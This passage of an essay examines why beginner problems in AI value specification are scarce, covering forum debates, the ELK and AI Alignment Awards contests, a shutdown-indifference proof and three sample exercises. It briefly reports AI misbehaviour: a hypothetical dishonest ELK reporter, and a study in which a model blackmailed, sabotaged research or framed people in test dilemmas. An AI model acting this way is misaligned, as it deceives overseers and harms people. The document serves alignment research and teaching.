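| Clear statement | Yes | Mostly one-line questions | Yes, in words | In part | Only after choosing a method and a property |
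| Test of success | A proof | None | None agreed | Survey data, for some tasks | A proof or a counterexample |
| Starting materials | A worked example, papers and useful proofs | Very few | Explanations of why it is hard | Earlier research | A large mathematical literature |
| Prerequisites | Implied by the mathematics | Implied by the audience | Not stated | Machine learning and some normative ethics | Implied by the mathematics |
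| Time estimate | None | None | None | Mostly more than a year or two | None |
| Someone to check the result | Nobody named, but specialists can check a proof | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named, but specialists can check a proof |

These scores are judgement calls, especially "in part", but the pattern for newcomers is fairly clear. A mathematics student can start on Skalse's question this week and will be able to tell when they have a correct answer. A philosophy graduate has the most relevant training for Dai's questions, but those come with the least guidance on how to start.

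## Why are entry problems for value specification rare?

Difficulty alone can't explain why entry problems for value specification are rare. Pure mathematics is hard too, and it has problems that have gone unsolved for centuries along with thousands that a student can finish in an afternoon. People who work on alignment, or decided not to, have suggested better reasons. Nobody can test these reasons directly, but we can compare them roughly by looking at other fields that share some features of value specification and lack others.

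### No agreed test of success

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works full-time on AI safety, explained in a 2025 reply to Wei Dai on the Effective Altruism Forum why he had not taken up the kinds of questions on Dai's 2019 list for philosophers. He had seriously considered them and thought them important, but chose instead to use ideas from decision theory to design and train safer artificial agents.

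Many of the questions already have a large academic literature. Thornley estimates that understanding one of them takes at least ten papers and a lot of thought, and that trying to resolve it probably takes a book, which few people will read. Even then, the philosopher will probably have only a best guess. Other philosophers may reject even a confident answer, sometimes because they have different bedrock intuitions, which argument can't change. His example is Derek Parfit, who spent decades on *On What Matters* trying to settle the main questions of ethics and persuaded very few colleagues. Bernard Williams, for example, didn't have the concept of a normative reason (roughly, a reason to act that holds whatever a person happens to want), and Parfit could do nothing to change that.

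In population ethics, which compares futures with different numbers of people, there are proofs that every possible theory has some unpleasant implication. A theory may have to rank an enormous population with lives barely worth living above a smaller one living very well, or else accept something that other people find just as bad. Philosophers disagree about which of these implications to accept.

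The lack of an agreed test for answers doesn't fully explain why entry problems are rare. The explanation fits mathematics, where experts can agree on whether a proof works, but not academic philosophy. Philosophers disagree about nearly everything on Dai's list, yet students write essays on these subjects every term and finish doctoral theses on them every year.

Thornley says that when philosophers are confident of something, it tends to be a small point, such as that one variant of a view faces a fatal objection. Two people can agree that the objection defeats that variant while disagreeing about whether the view is right in some other form. So a beginner can make a contribution that others recognise even though nobody can say what the final answer is. Judging an objection is less exact than checking a proof, but it is good enough for a first project.

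Researchers can also measure whether people agree on values without judging whether they are right. A commenter under *Reminder morality is unsolved* recommended work by the Meaning Alignment Institute, which collected values from a representative sample of 500 Americans. One question was how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The institute asked people what they would do in a real situation and which value is wiser in which context, and this helped Republicans and Democrats find values they could both accept.

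That is a real, measured result, but a measure of agreement would also count it as a success if a society agreed on something terrible. In the same discussion, Dai describes how filial piety in China became more and more extreme, until people admired someone for cutting off a piece of their own flesh to make medicinal broth for a sick parent. He thinks such a change feels like moral progress to the people involved.

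### Formal versions assume part of the answer

A developer can't easily avoid these disputes by having a machine infer a person's values from their behaviour, because many different sets of values fit the same behaviour equally well.

Suppose Maya buys a chocolate bar on nine afternoons out of ten. A common model gives the chance that she buys one as

P(buy) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βu))

Here u is how much more she values buying the bar than not buying it, and β is how reliably she acts on her values. If β is zero, she chooses at random, and if it is large, she almost always does what she values more. A negative β means she tends to act against her values. A 90% chance of buying requires β times u to equal the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2, and many combinations of β and u give that product.

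| β | u | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | Maya likes chocolate a lot and is a little careless |
| 2 | 1.1 | Maya likes chocolate less and chooses more carefully |
| −1 | −2.2 | Maya wants to stop and keeps giving in |

Watching her for another year wouldn't help, because all three versions fit what she does every afternoon equally well. Skalse and Abate's guarantee that such ambiguity is harmless in a familiar environment can't be relied on here, because it holds only if people tend to choose what they value. An assistant that accepted the first version would keep the cupboard stocked, while one that accepted the third would hide the chocolate.

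A negative β is a natural description of a smoker trying to quit, though it would be absurd as a description of Maya's whole life. The researcher could ask Maya what she wants, but she might say in the morning that she wants to stop smoking and at four o'clock that she doesn't, and someone would have to decide which statement counts. Any formal version of the problem therefore needs a rule for when a choice is a mistake, and that rule is a large part of what we wanted to find out.

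Carlsmith describes a related difficulty with moral concepts. Suppose an AI has to decide whether people may use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no single correct way to extend our existing moral practices to this case. People may still care a great deal that the AI extends them in "our" way but be unable to say what that way is, so a programmer who writes down one method makes the choice for them.

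In *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects*, Wentworth observes that some researchers never turn their abstract ideas into anything definite, while others do so too early, using ad hoc definitions. Advice that helps the first group will harm the second.

Underdetermination is a good reason to doubt that solving entry problems would settle what an AI should aim at. Skalse's problems and Anthropic's flawed-reward experiment are consistent with this doubt, since both take the standard as given. But underdetermination doesn't explain well why there are so few entry problems, because simplifying a problem usually makes them easier to write. The usual problem in robustness research also leaves out much of what makes real attacks dangerous, and researchers wrote thousands of papers on it.

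### Can the problem wait?

Perhaps few people write these problems because nobody needs the answers yet. A commenter under *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* suggested that people could address most of Dai's philosophical questions after building an artificial general intelligence, as long as it was corrigible.

Thornley holds a similar view. He expects a successfully aligned AI to be an assistant with no philosophical opinions it wants to act on, and he thinks such assistants could speed up philosophy enormously. An assistant could list every possible view on a question, then the serious objections to each one, the replies, and the objections to the replies. Human philosophers spend whole careers working out a small part of such a list. Later philosophers can't fully trust that part, because people make errors and checking philosophical work isn't much quicker than doing it.

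Dai doubts that the map would settle much, since philosophers who have read the same arguments already disagree. It might also be too big to read. If every argument has three serious replies, the tenth round contains 3¹⁰, or 59,049, replies, and reading that round alone at 20 a day would take about eight years. Many people would be tempted to let the AI draw the conclusion. Forethought, a research organisation, discussed in a podcast episode whether anyone could even tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy, and postponing the work doesn't provide the missing test for that.

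Dai gives his main answer in a draft he posted under *Reminder morality is unsolved*. He thinks alignment researchers imagine the AI serving someone like themselves, who questions their own values and wants to think carefully about them. An AI can help such a person in ordinary ways, by keeping them safe, gathering resources and leaving them to reflect. But many people have little interest in examining their values, and those values can drift a long way under social pressure. He argues that giving these people almost unlimited power could be as catastrophic as a takeover by a misaligned AI, because in both cases essentially random values would shape the universe.

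The commenter who had proposed waiting raised a further difficulty. If people can correct the AI, "who gets to decide when and how to correct it?" Even if philosophers found the right answers and developers built them in, the public could demand that developers replace them with wrong ones. Another commenter replied that we would then have to align whatever group controls the AI, which moves the original problem to that group without solving it.

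The first commenter suggested two ways to protect the decision. One was to write a test of philosophical competence, check it against outside assessments of philosophers, use it to find talent worldwide, and let the people selected work away from public pressure. The other was to form 20 separate groups of philosophers, pick one at random, and act on its conclusions only after 30 years. The random choice and the delay might well keep people honest. But the test would have to measure who is good at philosophy, and the outside assessors' standards for that would themselves be disputed.

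Carlsmith makes a more careful case for waiting. He accepts that a good future probably depends on getting many philosophical questions right, but denies that we must answer them now, or even know how we would answer them. People have always had to decide what to do next without knowing everything that would follow. Developers don't need sophisticated philosophy to recognise that an AI shouldn't kill everyone or lie about its motives, and an AI that is unsure about a harder question can often just ask.

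He makes an exception for manipulation, because people will rely on advanced AIs to help with the postponed research, and those AIs could manipulate them in the process. Suppose an assistant honestly tells its user that moral philosophy gives them a strong reason to care about something they now ignore, and offers to explain the best arguments. If the assistant overrates one kind of argument and is very good at explaining, has it helped the user or manipulated them? People need a reasonable answer to this question before such assistants are widely used.

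*Intent alignment without moral alignment* goes further and rejects the idea that people can keep coping with moral disagreement as they have so far, through democracy, debate and law. Powerful AI might make these useless or amplify them in ways nobody can reverse. Both this view and the more hopeful one are forecasts, and the choice between them depends mostly on how much time people would have to notice and correct a mistake.

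The argument for postponing these questions until AI can help is a weak explanation for the shortage, even if it is good advice. How a tiny transformer sorts ten numbers isn't urgent either, yet that problem is on a list. If urgency decided which problems got lists, we would expect at least one list on how an AI should understand manipulation, but the compilation of 22 lists seems to contain none. The argument did influence at least one able person, since Thornley is more optimistic than Dai about waiting, so it probably reduces the number of people available to write problems.

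### Should anyone cut up hard problems in advance?

The LessWrong user tsvibt thinks a list of the important problems isn't possible. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, posted in November 2025, tsvibt writes that "there's no list" and that newcomers can't read about what the problems are, because the field never managed to state them well or choose between them. People have to find the questions themselves, which tsvibt considers much of the work.

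One reason is that early assumptions are hard to undo. A newcomer who accepts someone else's account of the problem may work within it for years before doubting it. tsvibt thinks that staying with tidy empirical or mathematical questions leads back to searching where it is easiest to look. A comment under *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* suggests how broad the alternative can be. Another commenter complains there that metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophy makes progress, is "so hopelessly broad" that thinking hard enough about any problem leads to it.

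People who discuss Dai's work disagree about whether to narrow metaphilosophy. One argued that researchers will get nowhere unless they narrow it dramatically, and worried that they might otherwise use an unsolvable problem to justify very costly policies. Another replied that narrowing it too soon pushes researchers back into the strategies they hoped to replace. Both risks are real, and which matters more probably depends on the person. A beginner with no starting point is more likely to get nowhere than to narrow the subject too soon.

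Early interpretability suggests that a list of open problems can be useful even when a subject is vague. The field's basic concepts were unsettled in 2022, when Nanda listed 200 problems. People learned from them, and nobody has shown that the field would have found better concepts sooner without the list. Mathematicians consider choosing good questions a large part of their skill, but they still train students on questions that other people chose.

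In the post, tsvibt also recommends a beginner's exercise called Builder/Breaker, in which the player proposes a safe and useful AI, then looks for the fundamental reason the proposal can't work. A newcomer might break five proposals, rest, then invent one or two more and break those along with some from the literature. They should work on complete proposals, because people who examine one component at a time won't notice when a difficulty has moved to another. For example, one component might learn people's values from their honest reports, while the component that keeps the reports honest already depends on the AI having good values.

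Finding flaws in proposed value specifications is a clear task with plenty of material and quick feedback, although beginners still need someone to tell them whether an objection is fatal. Anyone could collect 20 proposals and publish them as a list of problems for beginners. This kind of work would therefore suit a list, even though some who describe it say that no such list can exist.

By its own account, the post gives no evidence or justification for this advice. tsvibt spent about a decade on the hard problem and mentored a number of people, with unknown success. The post also isn't mainly about values. It calls "Alignment to what?" an important question, but warns that newcomers often ask it because it is the easiest assumption to challenge, which lets them avoid learning what others have found. It is plausible that solving other people's problems doesn't teach you to find your own,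 and this agrees with what employers told MATS Research. The post's broader claim, that nobody should divide up a hard problem for beginners, has little support.

### Few people to write problems or check answers

A list needs someone to write it and, ideally, someone to look at the results. One philosopher in the forum discussions estimated that perhaps 50 philosophers engage with effective altruism or AI safety, and several of those work on other things. This philosopher was splitting research time about equally between essays on the growth of AI systems and more philosophical work. The essays were in greater demand and made it much easier to show progress, though the philosophical work was probably more important.

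Thornley noticed the same lack of demand. He thought that if AI researchers wanted this kind of philosophy, they would be discussing *On What Matters* or other existing books. Dai complained that alignment teams at AI companies have almost no professional philosophical oversight, and compared this to building a particle collider with engineers but no physicists. He exaggerated a little, since Thornley knew of at least a few philosophers working on alignment at Anthropic, but nobody in the exchange claimed there were many.

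Even the definition of the field can hide a need for philosophers. *Talent needs in technical AI safety* covers research on current AI technology and prefers theory with a strong foundation in experiments. A commenter objected that this definition excludes both pure mathematics and careful philosophy. A survey that starts from such a definition won't find much demand for philosophers, whether or not the field needs them. Some philosophers also don't know they could contribute. One person with a doctorate in philosophy told Dai privately that they hadn't realised their background might help with alignment.

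The commenter who wanted to postpone Dai's questions also wanted lists of neglected problems, and asked why they couldn't find one already. Dai pointed them to his own from 2019. He has since explained that he tried to include every philosophical problem relevant to AI safety, without ranking them, because he still hoped that a large share of philosophers would join in when the time came and have the resources they needed. Those philosophers could have scoped the problems themselves, but few came, and a graduate working alone can't easily do it.

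A lack of shared tools explains at most part of the shortage. TransformerLens and Nanda's notebooks gave interpretability beginners an advantage, and a newcomer who wants to build a toy version of Arbital's diamond problem has nothing similar. But finding an objection to a theory of how to combine preferences doesn't require a software library, so a lack of tools can't explain why Dai's questions attracted so little work.

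Here is how four fields compare on agreement about answers and on the supply of people.

| Field | Do experts agree on the answers? | Who sets and checks small problems? | Entry problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | Usually, once there is a proof | Many teachers and supervisors | Plentiful |
| Academic philosophy | Rarely | Many teachers and supervisors | Plentiful |
| Interpretability in 2022 | In part | A few people, one of whom wrote 200 problems | Plentiful |
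| Value specification | Rarely | Very few people | Rare |

Academic philosophy and value specification share many disputed questions, but philosophy has departments full of people whose job is to turn those questions into essay topics and mark the results, while value specification has hardly anyone. Skalse's problems also support the explanation that entry problems are rare because few people set and mark them. His problems have an excellent test of success, yet they come from one researcher who planned to move on to other work, and the test didn't lead to a second list or a mentor.

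But four fields are a very small sample, and the shortage of people may result from the missing test. Dai suspects that people on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum discuss decision theory and anthropic reasoning (how to draw conclusions from the fact that you exist to observe anything) more than equally relevant questions, such as the nature of values, because the more technical topics are easier to attack. He hasn't counted, but if he is right, even people in the same small group, with the same tools and audience, avoid the questions where progress is hardest to recognise.

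The most likely explanation combines the two. Few people set or check small problems about values, partly because anyone who works on the large ones has trouble showing progress to colleagues, funders or themselves. A funder could learn whether the shortage of people or the difficulty of showing progress matters more by paying three philosophers for a year to write small problems and mark the answers. If newcomers still finished almost none of them, the lack of a test for progress would look like the main obstacle.

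## Could more entry problems for value specification be written?

Prize money and patient marking have already made some very abstract alignment problems accessible to newcomers. Most of these problems were about keeping an AI honest or correctable rather than choosing what it should aim at, but the same methods could work for value specification.

### Contests and exercises

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, ran a contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem that Wentworth's imaginary Alice gave up on. Suppose an AI guards a diamond while people watch through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and blocks the camera with a screen that shows it still in place. The AI may know the diamond is gone, so developers train a "reporter" to answer questions about what the AI knows. But a reporter that works out what a person watching the video would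 believe could do as well in training as one that reports what the AI knows. Entrants had to propose a training method that produces the honest reporter.

The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* gave beginners a test of success and someone to check their results. It lists nine features of a situation that make the problem especially hard. The organisers had no full solution and did not require one to win. An entry earned at least $5,000 if it survived every known counterexample, so that the organisers would have to invent a new one to break it. Entrants could also email a rough outline and, if the organisers had time, learn whether it was on track.

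Some entrants suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the AI's internal state, reasoning that a dishonest reporter would give the same answer whenever the video looked the same. But a dishonest reporter could use that state to choose randomly among the stories that fit the video. This counterexample was already known, so the best of these entries earned only honourable mentions.

The first round of the Alignment Research Center's ELK contest brought in 30 proposals from 25 people, and eight people shared $70,000, according to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. By the end of the contest, the center had received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, made up of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. Nobody won the advertised maximum of $50,000. The organisers admitted to many fuzzy judgement calls and slightly inconsistent standards. Several entries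 contained ideas new to them, but most explored approaches they had already considered.

The Alignment Research Center's contest was an expensive way to produce research, but it probably did better as teaching, which was one of its main purposes. One entrant, who had never written machine-learning code, spent 20 to 30 hours on proposals that would have won $15,000 had they been eligible for a prize. They found no very promising solution, but came to understand the problem well enough to criticise the organisers' account of it. The center later published a paper on a narrower open problem that had become central to its approach.

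The AI Alignment Awards of 2023 also aimed at people who had never done alignment research. One contest was about how to stop an AI from competently pursuing the wrong goal in new situations, and the other was about how to build an AI that lets people shut it down. Entrants began with a 500-word summary. Some researchers disliked the subjective criteria and thought the judges came from too small a circle. The organisers answered that nobody had yet defined these problems well enough for precise criteria. *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* (2023) reports 118 entries, seven main prizes of $5,000 to $16,000 and five honourable mentions.

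Thornley won the largest prize, for theorems about shutdown and a proposed solution. By 2025 he was working on AI safety full-time, though one winner's career doesn't show what happened to everyone else.

Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for a proof that a newcomer could use as a model. Suppose we want an agent to pursue a goal without caring whether people shut it down. Two conditions seem reasonable:

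- If two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, the agent prefers the one with the better expected result.
- If one action gives a better result than another when shutdown happens, and also when it doesn't, the agent prefers that action.

Snyder proved that an agent that meets both conditions will have circular preferences. The proof uses four actions, and these invented numbers show how it can work:

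| Action | Chance of shutdown | Result if shut down | Result if not | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |

The first condition makes the agent prefer A to B and C to D. The second makes it prefer B to C, because 1 beats 0 and 11 beats 10, and D to A for a similar reason. The agent's preferences therefore form a cycle. Nate Soares, one of the judges, expected the result to be useful, because anyone can now ask which of the two conditions a proposed solution gives up.

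Vivek Hebbar, an alignment researcher, wrote a set of exercises in 2022 that doubled as an application to work with him and Soares. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute offered prizes of around $5,000 for excellent answers. One exercise is essentially Arbital's diamond problem. Hebbar asked people to submit every difficulty they noticed and to explain why each failed idea doesn't work, even if they found no promising scheme. This is a clever way to make a problem that is too hard for a beginner to solve into a feasible first project, though an experienced reader still has to judge the list of difficulties.

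Scott Garrabrant's exercises are closer to a textbook. They concern fixed points, which are inputs that a function leaves unchanged. For example, if a published forecast of a candidate's vote share affects how people vote, a fixed point is a forecast that still comes true after everyone has read it. Such a forecast must exist if the result changes without jumps as the forecast changes, because the result can't be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%, so the two must be equal somewhere in that range.

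*Fixed Points* contains about 30 exercises in three sets, followed by examples of research that uses them, including some open problems. Garrabrant asked readers to post their solutions as hidden text in the comments, and the first set, from November 2018, has 52 comments according to the forum index *exercises problem sets*. The exercises have definite answers and prepare people for the mathematical theory of agents. But they don't touch on values, and Garrabrant said they aren't directly connected to AI safety.

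### When a formal statement loses its subject

In 2026 a LessWrong user tried to make the field's open problems similarly precise. The user restated about a dozen of them, including value learning and corrigibility, as propositions that must be true or false, and wrote these with an AI model's help in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. The exercise turned up some useful distinctions. For example, the user separated the question of what people value from the question of whom those values apply to, and found little research on the second question.

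A commenter who read the code for debate, where AI systems argue in front of a judge, criticized two of its theorems. One appeared to show that a judge's error can certify a false claim, but it covered only a single example in which both the judge and the result were wrong. The other was a trivial inequality between whole numbers, with variables named after debate terms. The user accepted that the debate result was trivial and that one theorem's name was misleading. But the user said that other parts of the project had fuller derivations, and that the central propositions were assumptions for people to examine. The commenter agreed that real true-or-false versions of open problems could be important.

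A computer can confirm that a conclusion follows from some definitions, but a person has to judge whether the definitions still describe the original problem. That judgment is especially hard with values. In a proposition about whether a system has learned the goal that people "intend", for example, most of the dispute is about how to define "intend". A good entry problem should therefore come with a note of what it leaves out.

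### Three sample problems

The problems below are illustrations. None comes from a published list, and no beginner has tested them.

#### Theory: evidence that conflicts

Skalse left open how to act when different sources disagree about a person's preferences. Suppose someone says they prefer dark chocolate but usually picks milk. Dark scores 1 and milk 0 based on what they say, while dark scores 0.2 and milk 0.9 based on what they choose. A system that averages these scores gets 0.6 for dark and 0.45 for milk, so it always serves dark, even though dark scores only 0.2 based on the person's choices.

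A more cautious rule, which Skalse mentions, is to make the lowest score as high as possible. If the system serves dark with probability q, the statements give this policy an average score of q, and the choices give it

0.2q + 0.9(1 − q) = 0.9 − 0.7q

The lower of the two scores is highest when they are equal, at q = 0.9/1.7, or about 53%. The policy then scores about 0.53 by both sources. Another option is to maximize the product of the two scores, which gives q = 64%.

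To compare how well each rule works with more sources, the table shows how often it would serve dark after some changes that add no information about the person.

| Change to the evidence | Averaging | Highest lowest score | Highest product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 53% | 64% |
| The record of choices appears twice | 0% | 53% | 43% |
| A new source scores both chocolates 0.1 | 100% | Anything from 10% to 100% | 64% |
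| The scores from choices double | 0% | 75% | 64% |

A well-behaved rule would give the same answer in every row, but none of these rules does. The beginner's task is to find a rule that gives consistent answers without ignoring any informative source or choosing something that every source rates as worse, or to prove that no such rule exists.

One solution is to divide each source's scores by that source's highest score, then apply the cautious rule. This gives 56% in every row. But if the shop adds a third chocolate that scores 1.1 by the person's statements and 0 by their choices, the share of dark rises to 59%, even though the new chocolate is never served. Can any rule also avoid this problem? John Nash's 1950 theorem on bargaining, which singles out the product rule under very similar conditions, may settle the question, so part of the project is to find out whether it applies.

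A mathematician or a specialist in social choice could check an answer. The problem leaves out where the scores come from and whether the person's choices are mistakes. A compromise that is harmless with chocolate could also be absurd in other cases, since someone trying to quit smoking doesn't want an assistant that supplies cigarettes on 47% of days.

#### Experiment: principles that clash

The principles in documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution can conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such conflicts in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They took 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests that force a choice between the values in each pair. One request asks whether an internet company should charge poor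 rural customers less than wealthy urban ones, which sets social equity against business effectiveness.

Twelve models answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers from 0 (strong opposition to a value) to 6 (strong support for it), and each response received the score of the answer it most resembled. The standard deviation of the scores measures how much the models disagree. For example, if five models score 6, 5, 2, 1 and 1, the standard deviation is about 2.1. Zhang and colleagues used a threshold of 1.5, which guarantees that at least two models are three or more points apart. More than 70,000 of some 300,000 requests produced substantial disagreement.

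When Zhang and colleagues compared the answers of five OpenAI models with the Model Spec, disagreement among the models was a good sign of problems in the Spec itself. All five gave a problematic answer in 9.7% of the cases where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least. In some of these cases, two of the Spec's instructions conflicted directly, such as those to assume that users mean well and to withhold risky information. However, the judges were also language models, and any two of them agreed only about 70% of the time, so some apparent conflicts may only be differences in how the judges read the Spec. Zhang and colleagues published their data and suggested adding human feedback.

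Some human data already exists. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of several prompts. Their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of a model applying the Model Spec, but the study didn't have them weigh one principle against another. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) gives criteria for a good answer to each of 986 prompts, and participants wrote many of the criteria. Some criteria conflict with each other. For a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to avoid religious commentary and another is to give the Islamic context. In a follow-up study, people preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria only a little over 60% of the time.

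The beginner's task is to choose two principles from one published document, find cases where they conflict, and measure whether models and people resolve the conflicts the same way. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* (2026) splits Anthropic's document into 205 testable parts and OpenAI's into 197, so there are plenty of pairs to choose from. For each case, two readers should first confirm independently that both principles apply and that no answer satisfies both. The beginner then writes two answers, one favouring each principle, and asks 30 people and several models which is better.

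A fair comparison has to account for disagreement among people. If people split 70–30 on a case, two chosen at random agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A model that picks the majority answer agrees with a random person 70% of the time, the highest rate possible. The number of cases also matters. A model that picks the majority answer in 14 of 20 cases may be guessing, since coin flips would do at least that well about 6% of the time. For 42 of 60 cases, the same share, that chance is well under 1%.

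A second stage could test whether explaining the principles helps. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then compared several kinds of extra training:

| Extra training data | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 15% |
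| Similar dilemmas in which it also gives ethical reasons | About 3% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | About 1% |

The advice data was about a tenth the size of the data in the two rows above it. Training on it also improved results on a broader audit of the model's behaviour, while training on dilemmas like those in the test mostly improved the test score. Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why their methods work, and they experimented mainly on Anthropic's small and mid-sized models.

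A beginner could try a simple version of this without training a model. They would explain in half of the prompts why each principle exists, then check whether this moved the models' choices closer to people's. They should then repeat the test with a pair of principles they hadn't used while writing the explanations, because a good score on familiar cases can be misleading.

Anyone who runs evaluations could check the method and repeat the experiment from the published data. The people who wrote the document would have to explain what a principle was supposed to mean. The experiment doesn't address which principle ought to take priority, since a majority can be wrong about that.

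#### Philosophy: acting under moral uncertainty

Someone who is unsure which moral theory is correct still has to act. One approach is to use a rule that turns the person's confidence in each theory into a ranking of the options. The beginner's task is to state three plausible conditions for such a rule, then either prove that no rule can meet all three or find one that does. Here is a solved example to start from:

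1. The rule works for any theories and any levels of confidence in them.
2. If the person is more than 50% confident that one option is better than another, the rule ranks it higher.
3. The rule never ranks options in a circle.

Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug. It can give the dose to the sickest patient, the patient who would benefit most, or the winner of a lottery.

| Theory | Confidence | Best | Second | Worst |
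|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help whoever is worst off | 40% | Sickest | Most benefit | Lottery |
| Do the most good | 35% | Most benefit | Lottery | Sickest |
| Give everyone an equal chance | 25% | Lottery | Sickest | Most benefit |

The person is 65% confident that choosing the sickest patient is better than choosing the one who would benefit most, 75% confident that choosing the one who would benefit most is better than a lottery, and 60% confident that a lottery is better than choosing the sickest. These judgments form a cycle, so no rule meets all three conditions. The Marquis de Condorcet found the same pattern in voting in the eighteenth century.

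A student could next ask how far to raise the 50% bar to prevent circles. Each theory can support at most two of the three steps in a circle, so the three percentages add up to no more than 200%, and at least one must be two-thirds or less. With three options, a bar above two-thirds is therefore enough. With ten options, the bar would have to be above 90% by the same argument, and the rule would often fail to rank one option above another.

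After that, the student would have to supply a condition of their own. They might require that a 10% chance of doing something terrible can outweigh a 90% chance of doing slightly more good. To state this exactly, they would have to compare "terrible" in one theory with "slightly more good" in another, but the theories don't share a unit. The chocolate problem has the same difficulty, since doubling one source's scores changed the decision.

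A philosophy or logic teacher could check the proof, and a specialist could say whether it is new. The problem leaves out how much confidence each theory deserves. Disagreements about basic intuitions also remain, because people can reject any of the conditions.

#### The problems on the checklist

The time estimates are guesses for someone who already meets the prerequisites.

| What a beginner needs | Conflicting evidence | Clashing principles | Moral uncertainty |
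|---|---|---|---|
| Clear statement | Find a rule that ignores uninformative changes, or prove there is none | Measure how often models and people favour the same principle | Prove whether any rule can meet three stated conditions |
| Test of success | Proof or counterexample | A result that others can repeat, compared with agreement among people | Proof or counterexample |
| Starting materials | The chocolate example and theorems about bargaining | Published documents, requests and human rankings | The hospital example and Snyder's proof |
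| Prerequisites | Probability and simple proofs | Some Python, statistics and a small survey budget | Introductory ethics and logic |
| Time estimate | 2–6 weeks | 4–8 weeks | 2–4 weeks |
| Someone to check the result | A mathematician or social choice theorist | A researcher who runs evaluations or surveys | A philosophy or logic teacher |

The last row is the least complete because naming a kind of person who could check an answer is much easier than finding one who has time.

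### Would such problems mislead beginners?

A critic could say that each sample problem removes what makes value specification hard. A student who studies the tiny network in Nanda's sorting problem is still doing some interpretability, because the network is real. But a student who combines two sets of scores may not be doing any value specification, because someone else has already decided what the person's statements and choices are worth. After a few such projects, the student may come to see values as numbers that someone else supplies. Wentworth's complaint about easy results would then apply too, and the field could produce many theorems about rules that nobody should use. AI agents can already prove hard theorems, so the proofs might add little.

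This is a serious objection, and the 2026 attempt at formal statements gives it some support. Its writer had thought about alignment for years and still gave a trivial inequality a name that suggested a much stronger result. A beginner would be less likely to notice such a mistake.

But students in other subjects often work on simplified problems. People who learn Condorcet's result don't usually conclude that it tells them how to run a country, partly because a teacher explains what it leaves out. Working through an example can also make the omission easier to see. Readers can easily agree that people's evidence about their values may conflict and then forget it, but a rule that gives a smoker cigarettes on 47% of days is obviously missing something. The ELK entrant learned enough to criticise the organisers' account, which is modest evidence that a narrow task can improve someone's understanding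 of the wider problem.

Dai's list kept the hard questions intact, but he knew of no concrete follow-ups. For beginners, a simplified problem seems a better start than Dai's list if it states what it leaves out and ends by asking the student to write a page about the omission.

The danger is greatest with the experiment, because its result is the easiest to mistake for an answer. A company could take "the model agrees with 70% of people" as permission not to revise a principle. OpenAI was more careful with its own survey. It adopted some of the changes that participants' preferences suggested and deferred or rejected others. A beginner who publishes such a figure should also state which principle lost and who took part.
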